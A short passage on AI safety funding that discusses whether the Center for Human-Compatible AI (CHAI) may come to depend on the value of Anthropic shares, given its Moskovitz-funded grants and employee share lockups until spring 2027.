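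*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the share prices of the companies being scrutinized. As far as anyone can tell, this isn't yet true of CHAI. Its grants came from the fortune Moskovitz made at Facebook, and no known gift to the center came from selling Anthropic shares. That could change if Coefficient Giving renews its support with money from new donors. Russell would then be relying on the value of Anthropic, whose largest training runs he wanted to pause. CHAI may need the money before it faces that choice, because many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.
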